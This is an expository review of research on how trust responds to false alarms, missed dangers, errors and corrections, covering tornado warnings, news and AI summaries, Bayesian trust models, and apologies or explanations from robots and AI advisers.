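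Accuracy seemed to matter so little because a disclosed false alarm raised trust, and by more than a disclosed hit did. A hidden false alarm left trust roughly unchanged, but hidden hits and hidden all-clears lowered it, even though the managers had judged correctly. A hidden miss lowered trust by far the most. A disclosed miss lowered it much less, which is relevant to whether admitting an error helps.

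Eiser and White report similar patterns for travel vaccinations, computer viruses and the licensing of new drugs. They also found that when a doctor wrongly judged a situation to be safe, people lost trust in that doctor and, to a lesser degree, in doctors generally. Dhuliawala and colleagues saw something similar when an AI made errors in one subject and people then bet less on it in another.

If people judged an assistant in the same way, it would lose little trust, or even gain some, by wrongly telling them not to drink the water, and lose a lot by wrongly telling them it was safe. But the study understates how much false alarms damage trust. Participants only read about the alarm, whereas a resident would have to act on it. The missed danger led to a poisonous leak and the false alarm to nothing worse than a shutdown, so participants may have been reacting more to the harm than to the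 type of error. They were also predicting their own reactions to one event at a time. Eiser and White call the results preliminary and bring up the fable of the boy who cried wolf. People may tolerate one false alarm but stop heeding warnings after several.

People don't always distinguish so sharply between false alarms and misses. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) ran a laboratory experiment on how much people would pay for warning signals with different rates of these errors. Participants paid less for worse signals, but the drop was smaller than theory predicted, and a rule of thumb that treats both errors alike fitted the results best. These participants were buying a signal, whereas Eiser and White's were judging managers. People may prefer caution because of what they infer from a false alarm about someone's motives, in which case the preference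 might not extend to a machine.

### Do people stop listening after repeated false alarms?

American tornado warnings provide a test with real danger and many repetitions. About three in four are false alarms, a share that the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, tracks as its false-alarm ratio. Like selective risk, this ratio counts errors only among the warnings issued, so forecasters can lower it by warning less often and missing more tornadoes.

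The strongest evidence that false alarms cause harm comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas of the United States with different false-alarm ratios between 1986 and 2004, holding other factors constant. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They estimate that the fall in the national ratio over the period cut deaths by 4% to 11%. Their data don't record how people responded to warnings, so it is an inference that more people died because false alarms had led them to ignore warnings.

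For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people within a month of a tornado warning what they had done. Residents of counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. If the coefficients are effects per percentage point, a ratio ten points higher went with 18% lower odds of taking any protective action and about 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. Trainor and colleagues call this the first direct quantitative evidence of the false-alarm effect and urge caution about it.

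One reason for caution is that respondents hardly noticed the false alarms. When they were asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from one to ten, 65% answered one or two, although the official false alarm ratio was above 50% in most areas. A county's actual ratio did not predict its residents' estimates once other factors were controlled for, and those estimates did not predict how residents acted. Residents may have learned something from experience that they couldn't express as a number, or counties with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the model missed.

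In the largest survey, the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people had acted on a warning. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, respondents put the ratio at 39%, while the average in their counties was about 87%, and their estimates were uncorrelated with the actual ratios. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising by about 0.8% for each percentage point in their estimate. Perhaps people who follow warnings closely notice more of the false ones and also respond more often.

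This result is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than you would expect from the sample size. About 30% of the respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in five years had been a false alarm, and most of the rest lived in counties with very high false-alarm ratios. Because so few people received reliable warnings, the survey was unlikely to detect an effect of reliability.

*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015), another regional survey, found that people who thought the warning system made more errors trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Unlike the other two surveys, it found that people's impressions partly reflected the system's real record. However, people were only saying how they would respond to an imaginary warning, and those who already distrust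 the agency may remember more of its mistakes.

The tornado studies suggest that frequent false alarms probably reduce protective action somewhat, but much less than we would expect if people lost trust after each one. Most people in a laboratory study would soon stop following an aid if three in four of its warnings were false.

How people experience a false alarm may be part of the explanation. Respondents in Lim and colleagues' surveys reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. Asked about future warnings, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions, while 38% agreed that they would second-guess the warnings. The National Weather Service also has no procedure for telling the public that a warning was false, so a resident who sees a violent storm pass may count the warning as correct. Some of the people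 Trainor and colleagues questioned thought a false alarm could be justified, and a few said there was no such thing as a false alarm for tornadoes.

The overview *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (Victoria University of Wellington, 2026) concludes that false alarms generally do not make people less likely to respond, provided they understand the basis for the warning. A dark sky helps people understand a tornado warning, but they may see no reason for a siren that sounds on an ordinary day. In Carnation, a town in Washington State, a siren meant to warn of a dam failure went off falsely several times. If the dam did fail, residents might have no time to check whether the alarm was real. Yet one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait and try to find out, because she no longer trusted the siren, though she suspected that waiting was the wrong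 decision.

People can also respond less to warnings even when the warnings aren't false. *Civil Response to Government Alerts Declines During Russian Invasion of Ukraine* finds that people responded least to air-raid alerts after living under a prolonged emergency, and attributes this to alert fatigue. It estimates that responses to the alerts prevented 35% to 45% of civilian casualties, and that a further 8% to 15% of casualties in the later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as before. Tolerance for false alerts also depends on the danger. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning* (2026) found considerable tolerance for false earthquake alerts, but significantly more for false missile alerts.

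People can also ignore a warning without distrusting it. *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk* (Demuth, Vickery and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 survivors of two deadly tornadoes that struck Georgia on the same day in 2017. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day. The survivors had followed the threat closely, and many who did not take shelter felt they had no safe place to go. Neither of the mobile-home parks where most of the victims died had a storm shelter. A forecaster who saw only that these people stayed at home might have blamed false alarms.

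### What it costs to reduce false alarms

If false alarms do some harm, warning only when danger is more likely might reduce it. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this in a laboratory, where they could assign false alarms at random. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, at a cost of $1,000, or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. A computer aid recommended salting when the chance of freezing reached 10% for some groups, and 20%, 30% or 40% for others. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights.

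| Aid recommends salt from | Recommendations | False alarms | Share of recommendations that were false | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 |
| 20% chance | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 |
| 30% chance | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 |
| 40% chance | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 |

InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes a study in which 354 participants showed a cry-wolf effect, which LeClerc and Joslyn called moderate. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to how well participants decided or how often they followed the advice. They made worse decisions when the rate was at either extreme. Raising the threshold for a warning from 10% to 40% cut the share of false alarms by only 15 percentage points, and the decision aid then missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Showing people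 the chance of freezing along with the advice improved both their decisions and their willingness to follow it.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so this experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two errors. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) separated them in an online experiment with members of the British public. In each of ten seasons, participants received 500 points and a forecast of the chance of extreme weather, with a warning if the chance was 60% or more. They said how much they would pay for protection. For the first nine seasons, one group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts that gave false alarms in nearly half the seasons, and a third received forecasts that missed extreme weather in nearly half.

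People who had experienced many false alarms paid less for protection after a warning, but behaved normally when there was no warning. People who had experienced many misses paid more when there was no warning, as one would expect, but also when there was one. They had lost faith in the all-clear without starting to ignore alarms. They also took less notice of the exact probability in a warning, which made them more likely to overspend on small risks. All these effects were small compared with that of the forecast probability itself, which people continued to use.

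Experiments with automated machine alarms partly agree. Hembach-Stunden and colleagues cite studies in which people who had experienced more misses looked for more information when the alarm was silent. False alarms also made people less willing to trust silence in one study but not in another, so the evidence is mixed on whether one kind of error changes the response to the opposite signal.

This suggests that the two errors would lead the resident with the tap to form different habits. After several false warnings, they might be less likely to boil the water the next time the assistant advised it. One false reassurance might lead them to boil it whatever the assistant said, which is safe but makes correct reassurances useless. A single trust score could fall by the same amount in both cases, so it might not distinguish between them.

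### Newspaper errors and AI summaries

Newspapers publish small errors every day, and most readers never notice them. For *Accuracy Matters* (2005), Scott Maier asked people cited in stories in 14 American newspapers to check the reporting. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories, and they rated a newspaper as less credible the more errors it made and the more serious those errors were. Unlike most readers, these people knew the facts first-hand. Ordinary readers can't lose trust over a mistake they don't notice, although they can lose it over a scandal that other media report.

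Trust in the press as a whole seems to depend on things other than accuracy. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 32% in 2016, rose to 45% by 2018 and fell to 28% by 2025. Much of the rise between 2016 and 2018 came from Democrats, whose trust grew far more than that of Republicans, which suggests that political attitudes had more to do with it than any change in accuracy. A newspaper's mistakes may still affect its own readers' trust, but a national poll can't detect that.

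AI assistants make blame harder to assign, because they summarise journalism under the names of the outlets that produced it. BBC and Ipsos' *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 British adults and workshops with 36 more. Everyone surveyed saw an AI news summary containing a real error made by a leading assistant. Half also learned that journalists had checked the summary and found errors of a particular type.

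When asked about different errors, 84% of respondents said a factual mistake would have a major impact on their trust in an AI summary. The figures were 81% for opinion presented as fact, 76% for wrong sources and 73% for opinions the assistant had added. These are predictions by people who were already thinking about errors. Learning about errors had a smaller measured effect. The share who instinctively disagreed that they trusted AI to summarise news for them rose by 11 percentage points. BBC and Ipsos also found that some people went back to skimming once a later summary looked tidy and cited familiar names.

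Respondents placed some of the blame on news outlets. Asked who was at fault for an error, 20% blamed the AI technology, 18% its provider and 13% the news provider. When shown a statement that the news source should be held responsible, 35% instinctively agreed. In a related report by the BBC and the EBU, an alliance of public broadcasters, 42% of adults said they would trust the original source less after an error in an AI summary. The size of the effect depends on the question, and the BBC has an interest in the answer. Still, the workshops suggest how an AI error can affect trust in a news outlet. One participant, on seeing the BBC's name beside a faulty summary, wondered "what's the BBC doing involved in this?"

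Workshop participants tended to blame the AI for technical errors such as a wrong date, but they put more of the blame on the news outlet when an error changed the meaning of a story. This is unfair to an outlet that reported the story correctly, but a reader who sees only the summary can't know that it did.

A public authority could lose trust in the same way. Suppose the assistant tells the resident at nine o'clock that the water is safe, citing the utility's seven o'clock notice but leaving out the time. If the water was contaminated in between, the resident may blame the utility for a notice that was correct when it went out. The resident may then doubt the utility's next notice, even if it tells people to boil their water. Nobody has yet measured this kind of spillover with real emergency warnings.

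## Is the asymmetry a bias or sound reasoning?

Even someone who gave every event exactly the right weight would show some trust asymmetry. When a source is usually right, people expect another right answer, so they learn more from a wrong one. Researchers on automation often call the asymmetry a negativity bias, which implies that people give errors more weight than they deserve. Separating bias from sound reasoning requires knowing how far trust should fall after an error.

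### What an unbiased observer would do

Suppose the resident of the flooded city treats trust as an estimate of the chance that the assistant's next answer will be right. The resident doesn't know the assistant's true accuracy but considers some values more plausible than others. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a Beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which work like counts of right and wrong answers. These counts can include a first impression, treated as a certain number of answers. The total count is n = a + b, and the mean of the curve, m = a/n, represents the resident's trust.

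Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then requires only counting. A right answer adds one to a, so trust becomes (a + 1)/(n + 1). A wrong answer adds one to b, so trust becomes a/(n + 1). Subtracting the old value, a/n, gives the size of each change:

- rise after a success = (1 − m)/(n + 1)
- fall after a failure = m/(n + 1)

A failure therefore moves trust m/(1 − m) times as far as a success does. With a total count of 10, the changes are as follows.

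| Trust before (m) | Fall after a failure | Rise after a success | Ratio of fall to rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.027 | 0.064 | 0.4 |
| 0.50 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.064 | 0.027 | 2.3 |
| 0.80 | 0.073 | 0.018 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 9 |

Suppose a resident's trust in an assistant is 0.9, based on nine right answers and one wrong one. Another wrong answer lowers it to nine out of 11, or 0.82. The assistant then needs nine right answers in a row to bring the record to 18 out of 20 and trust back to 0.9. Trust recovers this slowly even though the resident counts every answer equally and holds no grudge.

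The asymmetry keeps trust accurate. If an assistant gave nine right answers for every wrong one and each answer moved trust by the same amount, trust would climb well above the assistant's actual accuracy of 0.9. A fall nine times as large as each rise prevents this.

With longer experience, each outcome changes trust less, but the number of successes needed to offset a failure stays the same. With a total count of 100 instead of 10, a failure lowers trust only from 0.90 to 0.89, and restoring it still takes nine successes. A long-standing user should therefore be less shaken by one error than a newcomer.

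The benchmark reverses the asymmetry for a source that people distrust. At a trust of 0.3, a success should raise trust more than twice as much as a failure lowers it. But people who distrusted the nuclear industry found bad news more informative than good, so simple counting cannot explain their reaction.

### How real reactions compare

In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, trust fell 2.6 and 3.1 times as much after a failure as it rose after a success in the two matched pairs. An unbiased observer would show the same ratios at a trust of 0.72 and 0.76, which is reasonable for aids that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. For the 80% and 90% aids, an unbiased observer's ratios would be four and nine, so participants' reactions were, if anything, less lopsided than those aids justified.

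The size of the changes is plausible too. In the benchmark, the rise and the fall add up to 1/(n + 1), where n is the total count. The two pairs add up to 5.8 and 4.9 points out of 100, which gives an n of about 16 and 19. Participants were on average halfway through 40 trials, so they reacted roughly as people with that much experience should.

If the changes stayed the same size, trust in an aid would gradually fall if its accuracy was below the break-even point of 72% to 76%, even if most of its answers were right. At 60% accuracy, trust would rise 1.6 points after each success and fall 4.2 after each failure, an average loss of 0.7 points per trial, or about 29 points over 40 trials. In the benchmark, however, the changes adjust as trust falls, so trust settles at 60% instead of continuing to fall.

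However, a trust rating is not a probability. Participants marked a line from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", without being told that 70 should mean "right 70% of the time". With only two pictures to choose from, an aid that is right half the time does no better than chance, so a sensible person might rate it zero. Final trust was below the true accuracy of all three aids, but that doesn't prove that people trusted them too little. The ratio of falls to rises would also change if participants compressed one end of the scale, though not if they stretched the whole scale evenly. The close match with the benchmark is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that people reasoned correctly.

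### When failures count for more than they should

A better test lets failures and successes carry different weights and works out from people's ratings what those weights are. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, did this with a Beta trust model. A success adds a weight wₛ to the count of right answers, and a failure adds a weight w_f to the count of wrong ones. If the aid is right a share r of the time, trust eventually settles at

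r·wₛ / (r·wₛ + (1 − r)·w_f)

With equal weights, trust settles at r, the aid's actual accuracy. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust in an aid that is right 90% of the time settles at 82%, and trust in one that is right 70% of the time settles at 54%. More experience never corrects this error. In this model, unequal weights are therefore the sign of bias. A large fall in trust after a failure is not, because equal weights also produce large falls.

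Guo and Yang fitted the model to trust ratings from 39 people who steered simulated drones while an automatic detector checked the drones' images for threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions were typically off by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 10 for a model based on Lee and Moray's. For most participants, the fitted weight was larger for failures than for successes, which is some evidence of real bias.

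A larger experiment suggests that the bias is concentrated in a minority. In *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, Chung and Yang (2024) gave 130 people a similar task with a detector that was right only 62% to 70% of the time. They sorted participants into three groups by average trust and how well the model predicted it.

| Group | People | Weight of a success | Weight of a failure |
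|---|---|---|---|
| "Bayesian decision makers" | 91 | 2.21 | 1.88 |
| "Disbelievers" | 25 | 0.43 | 6.48 |
| "Oscillators" | 14 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Everyone | 130 | 1.64 | 2.57 |

Averaged over everyone, a failure counted about 1.6 times as much as a success. But in the largest group, successes counted slightly more than failures, and most of the extra weight on failures came from the 25 disbelievers. The oscillators' trust swung so widely that the model predicted it poorly, so their weights mean little.

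The disbelievers distrusted the detector before they saw it make an error; the model puts their trust at about 0.18 before the first trial. At that level, an unbiased observer's trust should rise more than four times as far after a success as it falls after a failure. But with the disbelievers' average weights, a failure moved trust about three times as far as a success. They saw the result of every trial, so they had enough information to revise their opinion. They also checked the pictures themselves in 78% of trials, compared with 51% for the largest group. This did not make them significantly better at finding threats, and they steered worse. Their distrust lowered their scores even though the detector was mediocre.

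Both experiments assumed that the aid's ability stayed the same. But a developer can change an AI assistant overnight, and then its old answers should count for less. Suppose the resident always gives the newest answer a tenth of the total weight. One failure then lowers trust from 0.90 to 0.81, however long the earlier record, but about six successes restore it, instead of nine. Someone who thinks the assistant may have changed is therefore right to react strongly to a recent error, but should also regain trust sooner.

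### When a success tells people more than an error

If people had a fixed habit of overweighting errors, it should appear with any kind of AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested 200 people with AIs that misstated their confidence in different ways. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, were told the answer immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement. The colours were equally numerous, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

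The AI was right 50% of the time in all four conditions, which differed only in what its stated confidence meant. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, the benchmark gives no reason for either to change trust more than the other.

| Condition | Confidence above which the AI was probably right | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
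| Overconfident | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | None: low confidence meant it was probably right | 42% | 69% |

To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assumed that people translate the AI's stated confidence, c, into their own estimate, v, of the chance that it is right:

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w · log(c/(1 − c))

The logarithms convert probabilities into a scale on which 50% is zero. The number b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the person's estimate whatever confidence the AI states, and w is how strongly the person responds to differences in stated confidence. After each trial, the person compares the estimate with the result and adjusts b and w. A learning rate determines how large the adjustment is for a given gap between estimate and result, and the model allows different rates for right and wrong answers.

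With the overconfident AI, the learning rate for baseline trust was higher when the AI was wrong (0.46) than when it was right (0.29), but with the underconfident AI it was lower when the AI was wrong (0.14) than when it was right (0.51). This reversal shows that people were not simply more sensitive to errors. At the start, participants who saw a stated confidence of 50% thought the AI had about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials, the fitted estimate had fallen to about 13% for the overconfident AI and risen to about 92% for the underconfident one.

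This makes sense if people are trying to learn what stated confidence means. Suppose the resident wonders whether an assistant that says it is 95% sure is right 95% of the time or only 70%. A wrong answer is six times as likely if the true figure is 70%, while a right answer is only about a quarter less likely. It therefore takes about six right answers to offset the effect of one confident error on the odds. When an assistant says it is only 5% sure, the same reasoning implies that a right answer is more informative than a wrong one.

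The learning rates are estimates from a model that matched 75% of individual decisions, and participants lost nothing by believing the AI. The estimates show that people can learn from successes and errors according to how informative each is, at least when only a cent is at stake and feedback is immediate. Even then, some participants failed to learn the unusual pattern in the reversed condition, where 44% still judged no more than 60% of the later trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions.

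### What the benchmark does not explain

Outcome bias is harder to justify. In the picture experiment, trust fell by 5.0 points when people followed bad advice and by 3.7 when they ignored it. Higher trust beforehand could explain part of this difference, since the benchmark predicts a larger fall from a higher starting point. But to explain all of it, trust would have had to be about 35% higher before people followed the advice than before they ignored it, for example 0.9 instead of 0.67. Differences between trusting and sceptical people can't explain it, because Yang and colleagues compared the same people's reactions in both situations.

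They also call it a bias that trust rose more when the aid was right about a picture the person had got wrong. This may be sound reasoning, because a picture that someone gets wrong is probably harder than average, and success on a hard question is better evidence of ability than success on an easy one.

Another discrepancy is that the changes in trust did not vary significantly with the aid's reliability. Once people have learned how good an aid is, the benchmark ratio should be about 2.3 for the 70% aid and 9 for the 90% aid. Participants seem to have reacted to each success or failure in much the same way whichever aid they had, so the difference in final trust would have come from the number of failures they saw. However, participants didn't know the reliability at first, and 75 people divided among three groups may have been too few to reveal a difference.

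The benchmark also does not easily explain losses of trust that outlast a long run of good answers. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting game, five confident errors lowered bets for the rest of the session. Suppose someone counted every result equally, starting from one imagined right answer and one imagined wrong one. After ten ordinary items and the five errors, they would estimate the AI's accuracy at 0.47, compared with 0.68 if they had seen 15 ordinary items. After all 60 items, the estimates would be 0.64 and 0.69, so almost three-quarters of the gap would have closed, whereas the real bets did not recover at all.

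Bets reflect how sure people are of their judgment of the AI as well as how accurate they think it is, so they need not follow this calculation exactly. A run of five errors may also suggest a fault that could return, so some caution may be reasonable even after the AI seems to work again. But a complete lack of recovery over 45 items is hard to explain just by counting the AI's right and wrong answers.

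### People who leave do not see the improvement

Outside the laboratory, people can stop using an AI they distrust. Eiser (2004) explains in *Public Perception of Risk*, a report for the British government's Foresight programme, that people learn whether something is good by trying it, so those who avoid it never find out whether their fear was justified.

Eiser and two colleagues demonstrated the effect with a computer game in which players had to learn which kinds of bean to eat. Good beans gave energy, bad ones made the player ill, and a player who found too few good ones "died". The only way to learn about a bean was to eat it. Players became good at avoiding the bad beans, but they also kept avoiding some good ones. A player who wrongly trusted a bean ate it and discovered the mistake, but a player who wrongly avoided one got no feedback to correct the error. A simulated learner that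 got feedback only from the beans it ate made the same mistakes.

This could make trust slow to return even if everyone weighed evidence perfectly. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, and many residents initially trust it as if they had already seen it give nine right answers and one wrong one. Each resident stops using it if trust falls below 0.85, because calling the utility then seems worth the trouble. A single error among the first three answers is enough to bring trust below 0.85. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, so more than a quarter of the residents would stop using the assistant within three answers, although their initial estimate of its accuracy was exactly right. If its developers later improved it, these people would not notice because they would no longer be using it.

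Giving up on an assistant can be sensible, since nobody should drink water that may be unsafe just to test the assistant's advice. Users can test it more safely by checking its answers before acting on them, or by asking about matters where an error does no harm. However, accurate answers about recipes are only weak evidence that it is reliable about water safety.

One-sided feedback can also preserve undeserved trust. If the assistant wrongly says that the water is unsafe and the resident boils it, nothing exposes the false alarm. Eiser adds that people can remain too optimistic when harm comes late or only occasionally. Someone who falls ill days after drinking contaminated water may never connect the illness with the assistant's answer.

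### Why a lie can end trust at once

If we only count right and wrong answers, we treat every error as a sign of limited ability. But an error can also be a sign of bad motives, and then a single one may matter far more. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models someone who must decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are unknown. Only actions can show reliability, so the adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. However, an adviser with bad motives can build a reputation the same way, then exploit it by lying when that is to their advantage (Sobel, 1985; Morris, 1997).

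Bayes' rule shows what a false statement does in this situation. Let q be the probability that the adviser is honest, h the chance that an honest adviser would make a false statement, and d the chance that a dishonest one would. After a false statement,

new q = q·h / (q·h + (1 − q)·d)

If honest advisers know the truth and always tell it, h is zero and the new q is also zero. The number of true statements the adviser made before doesn't matter, because only a dishonest adviser could have made the false statement. Later true statements cannot help either, because the formula for updating after a true statement multiplies the old q, which is now zero. A person can therefore permanently lose trust in an adviser after one false statement without being biased.

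The result changes if honest advisers sometimes make mistakes. Suppose q, the probability that an adviser is honest, is 0.9, and that honest advisers are wrong 10% of the time while dishonest ones make false statements 30% of the time. One false statement lowers q only to 0.75, and about five true ones restore it. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) applies the same rule to an institution that makes regular public announcements, such as a health agency warning about infections. In the model, even the kind of institution the public hopes for sometimes gives a false warning, so one false warning does not destroy an institution's reputation.

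This helps explain why falsified records damaged trust in Slovic's nuclear plant more than an accident that staff brought under control, because even careful managers can have an accident, but honest ones don't falsify records. It may also explain why people who distrust an industry give it little credit for good behaviour. If they believe dishonest managers would behave well for a while to build a reputation, good behaviour is weak evidence of honesty. In Mathevet and colleagues' model, an institution lies most freely when its reputation is very high, and the public still follows its advice.

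In the flooded city, how much trust should fall depends on why the answer was false. If the assistant called the water safe because it relied on the utility's outdated seven o'clock notice, the error is evidence about how well it handles old information, and trust in the assistant should fall by a limited amount. If the utility knew at seven that the water was contaminated and said it was safe, the resident has good reason to stop believing its notices altogether, at least until different people are in charge.

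The resident often can't tell which of these happened. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended Sobel's model to advisers whose own information is imperfect. Because an honest adviser can also be wrong, a dishonest one can deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Forgiving every error would therefore protect dishonest sources, while treating every error as a lie would drive people away from honest ones.

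Harsh judgement can also change what honest advisers are willing to say. Morris gives the example of a competent scientist who observes something very surprising. Poor scientists report surprising results more often, so reporting this one could make the scientist look incompetent and lead people to ignore later findings. The scientist may therefore keep quiet, even though the result is true and useful.

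## Does admitting an error restore trust?

People often say they value news organisations that admit their errors, yet prominent retractions are rare. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether retracting a story lowers trust in the outlet that published it. The researchers showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed, in which a tweet from the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a man had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. They had adapted the tweet from a real story that the CBC later retracted.

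Participants then saw a second feed containing a retraction by the CBC, a third party's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither. The table compares the first three groups with the group that saw neither. Both outcomes are in points on a four-point scale.

| Second feed | Gain in accuracy of belief | Fall in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Third party's doubts | 0.16 | 0.06 |
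| Both, CBC first | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Both, third party first | 0.57 | 0.14 |

After the retraction alone, 19% of participants still thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 63% of those who saw no correction. The retraction improved beliefs by 0.91 standard deviations and lowered trust in the CBC by 0.12. The benefit to readers was much larger than the loss of trust, but the CBC alone bore that loss. Freitag and colleagues call this the corrections dilemma.

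The 0.11-point fall in trust includes the effect of the error itself as well as any effect of admitting it, because people in the comparison group never learned that the story was wrong. Trust fell most among people who trusted the media most, which is also what would happen if people responded to the error without bias.

The loss of trust from admitting an error is easier to see among people who had already read the third party's doubts, for whom the CBC's retraction lowered trust by a further 0.08 points. They still learned something new from the retraction, because the third party had only asked why the outlet relied on such a source, and 53% of the people who saw its tweet but no retraction still believed the story. The retraction lowered trust by about 0.13 points for each point of accuracy gained, compared with 0.38 for the third party's tweet. The second ratio is very rough because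 it divides one small effect by another, but an outlet may well lose less trust by correcting a story than by leaving a critic to convince the same number of readers.

The order of the two messages had no measurable effect on trust, so the CBC gained no detectable protection by admitting its error first. The experiment covered one story from an outlet that few Americans had strong views about, and it measured trust immediately afterwards. It therefore can't show whether routinely correcting errors promptly builds trust over years.

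### Correcting other people's errors

Journalists can lose trust even by correcting an error that someone else made. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) reports two experiments in Chile with 1,472 people in total. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs about equally well in every format the researchers tried. But people who read political fact-checks trusted the news less than the control groups did and saw the media as more biased. The effect was strongest when a fact-check contradicted a false claim that favored the reader's side.

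A correct fact-check looks like a journalist's mistake to someone who is sure the false claim is true. Tone may also matter. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* quotes a researcher who thinks contradicting someone is a negative act and so invites suspicion.

*Does fact-checking influence media trust?* (Wouters, Wittner Franckx and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a longer study. It surveyed people in Flanders three times in the six months before the 2024 elections and found that those who came across more fact-checks tended to trust the media more. People who already trust the media may simply read more fact-checks, so this doesn't contradict the Chilean result. Still, a fall in trust straight after one fact-check may not last. For an AI assistant, the Chilean experiments mean that a correct answer can reduce trust when it contradicts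 the user, so developers can't treat lost trust as a sign of error.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

Researchers who study trust in robots usually compare four responses to a mistake. An apology expresses regret, a denial rejects responsibility, an explanation gives the cause, and a promise commits the robot to doing better. *Robots who goof*, from the University of Michigan School of Information, describes an early comparison in which people rated a robot's integrity and goodwill higher after apologies than after denials, and higher still after promises.

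*Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023) examined what happens when the mistakes continue. According to the University of Michigan, 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and followed each one with one of the four responses. After three mistakes, none of the responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness.

We should expect this if people learn from evidence. When a robot apologises and then fails again, people learn that the apology did not predict better work, and a broken promise is worse. But three mistakes may not be a fixed limit. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that trust may not have had time to recover before the robot failed again.

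Their own experiment allowed more time after a single breach. Thirty-eight people, 19 in each group, played a firefighting game with a robot partner. Halfway through, the robot declined a request for help because it was leading someone out of the building, which the player couldn't see. It told one group only "I'm busy" and told the other that it had to help someone evacuate first. It came to help both groups 30 seconds later.

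The explanation did little to soften the first reaction. On a scale from 1 to 10, trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 without it and from 7.95 to 4.74 with it. By the end of the game, trust had recovered to 6.21 without the explanation and 7.89 with it. But on a longer questionnaire given before and after the game, trust fell by similar amounts in the two groups, 6.4 and 5.8 points from a starting level of about 71. Explaining may help trust recover, but the study had too few players to be sure.

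The robot had also refused for a good reason and made no factual error, so its closest equivalent is an assistant that abstains. The resident of the flooded city might regain trust sooner if the assistant said "I can't tell, because the last notice is two hours old" than if it said only "I can't help with that."

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tested how errors in financial advice affect trust, using imaginary investments. The study gave three rounds of advice to 294 South Koreans with experience of investment funds. Half of the participants were advised by a human and half by an AI. Everyone received good advice in the first round. In the second, about two-thirds received advice that lost money, and half of those then read an explanation of the loss. The table shows average trust on a seven-point scale.

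| Group | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

The single error clearly lowered trust, and the drop did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. The final ratings give little reason to think that explaining the error left people with more trust. Han and Ko conclude that explanations helped trust recover, because it rose more between the second and third rounds among people who had read one. But the two groups started and finished almost level, so the difference must come from their second-round ratings. By the paper's account, participants gave those ratings before they read the explanation, so the explanation cannot have caused the difference. Most of the recovery seems to have come from receiving one more piece of good advice.

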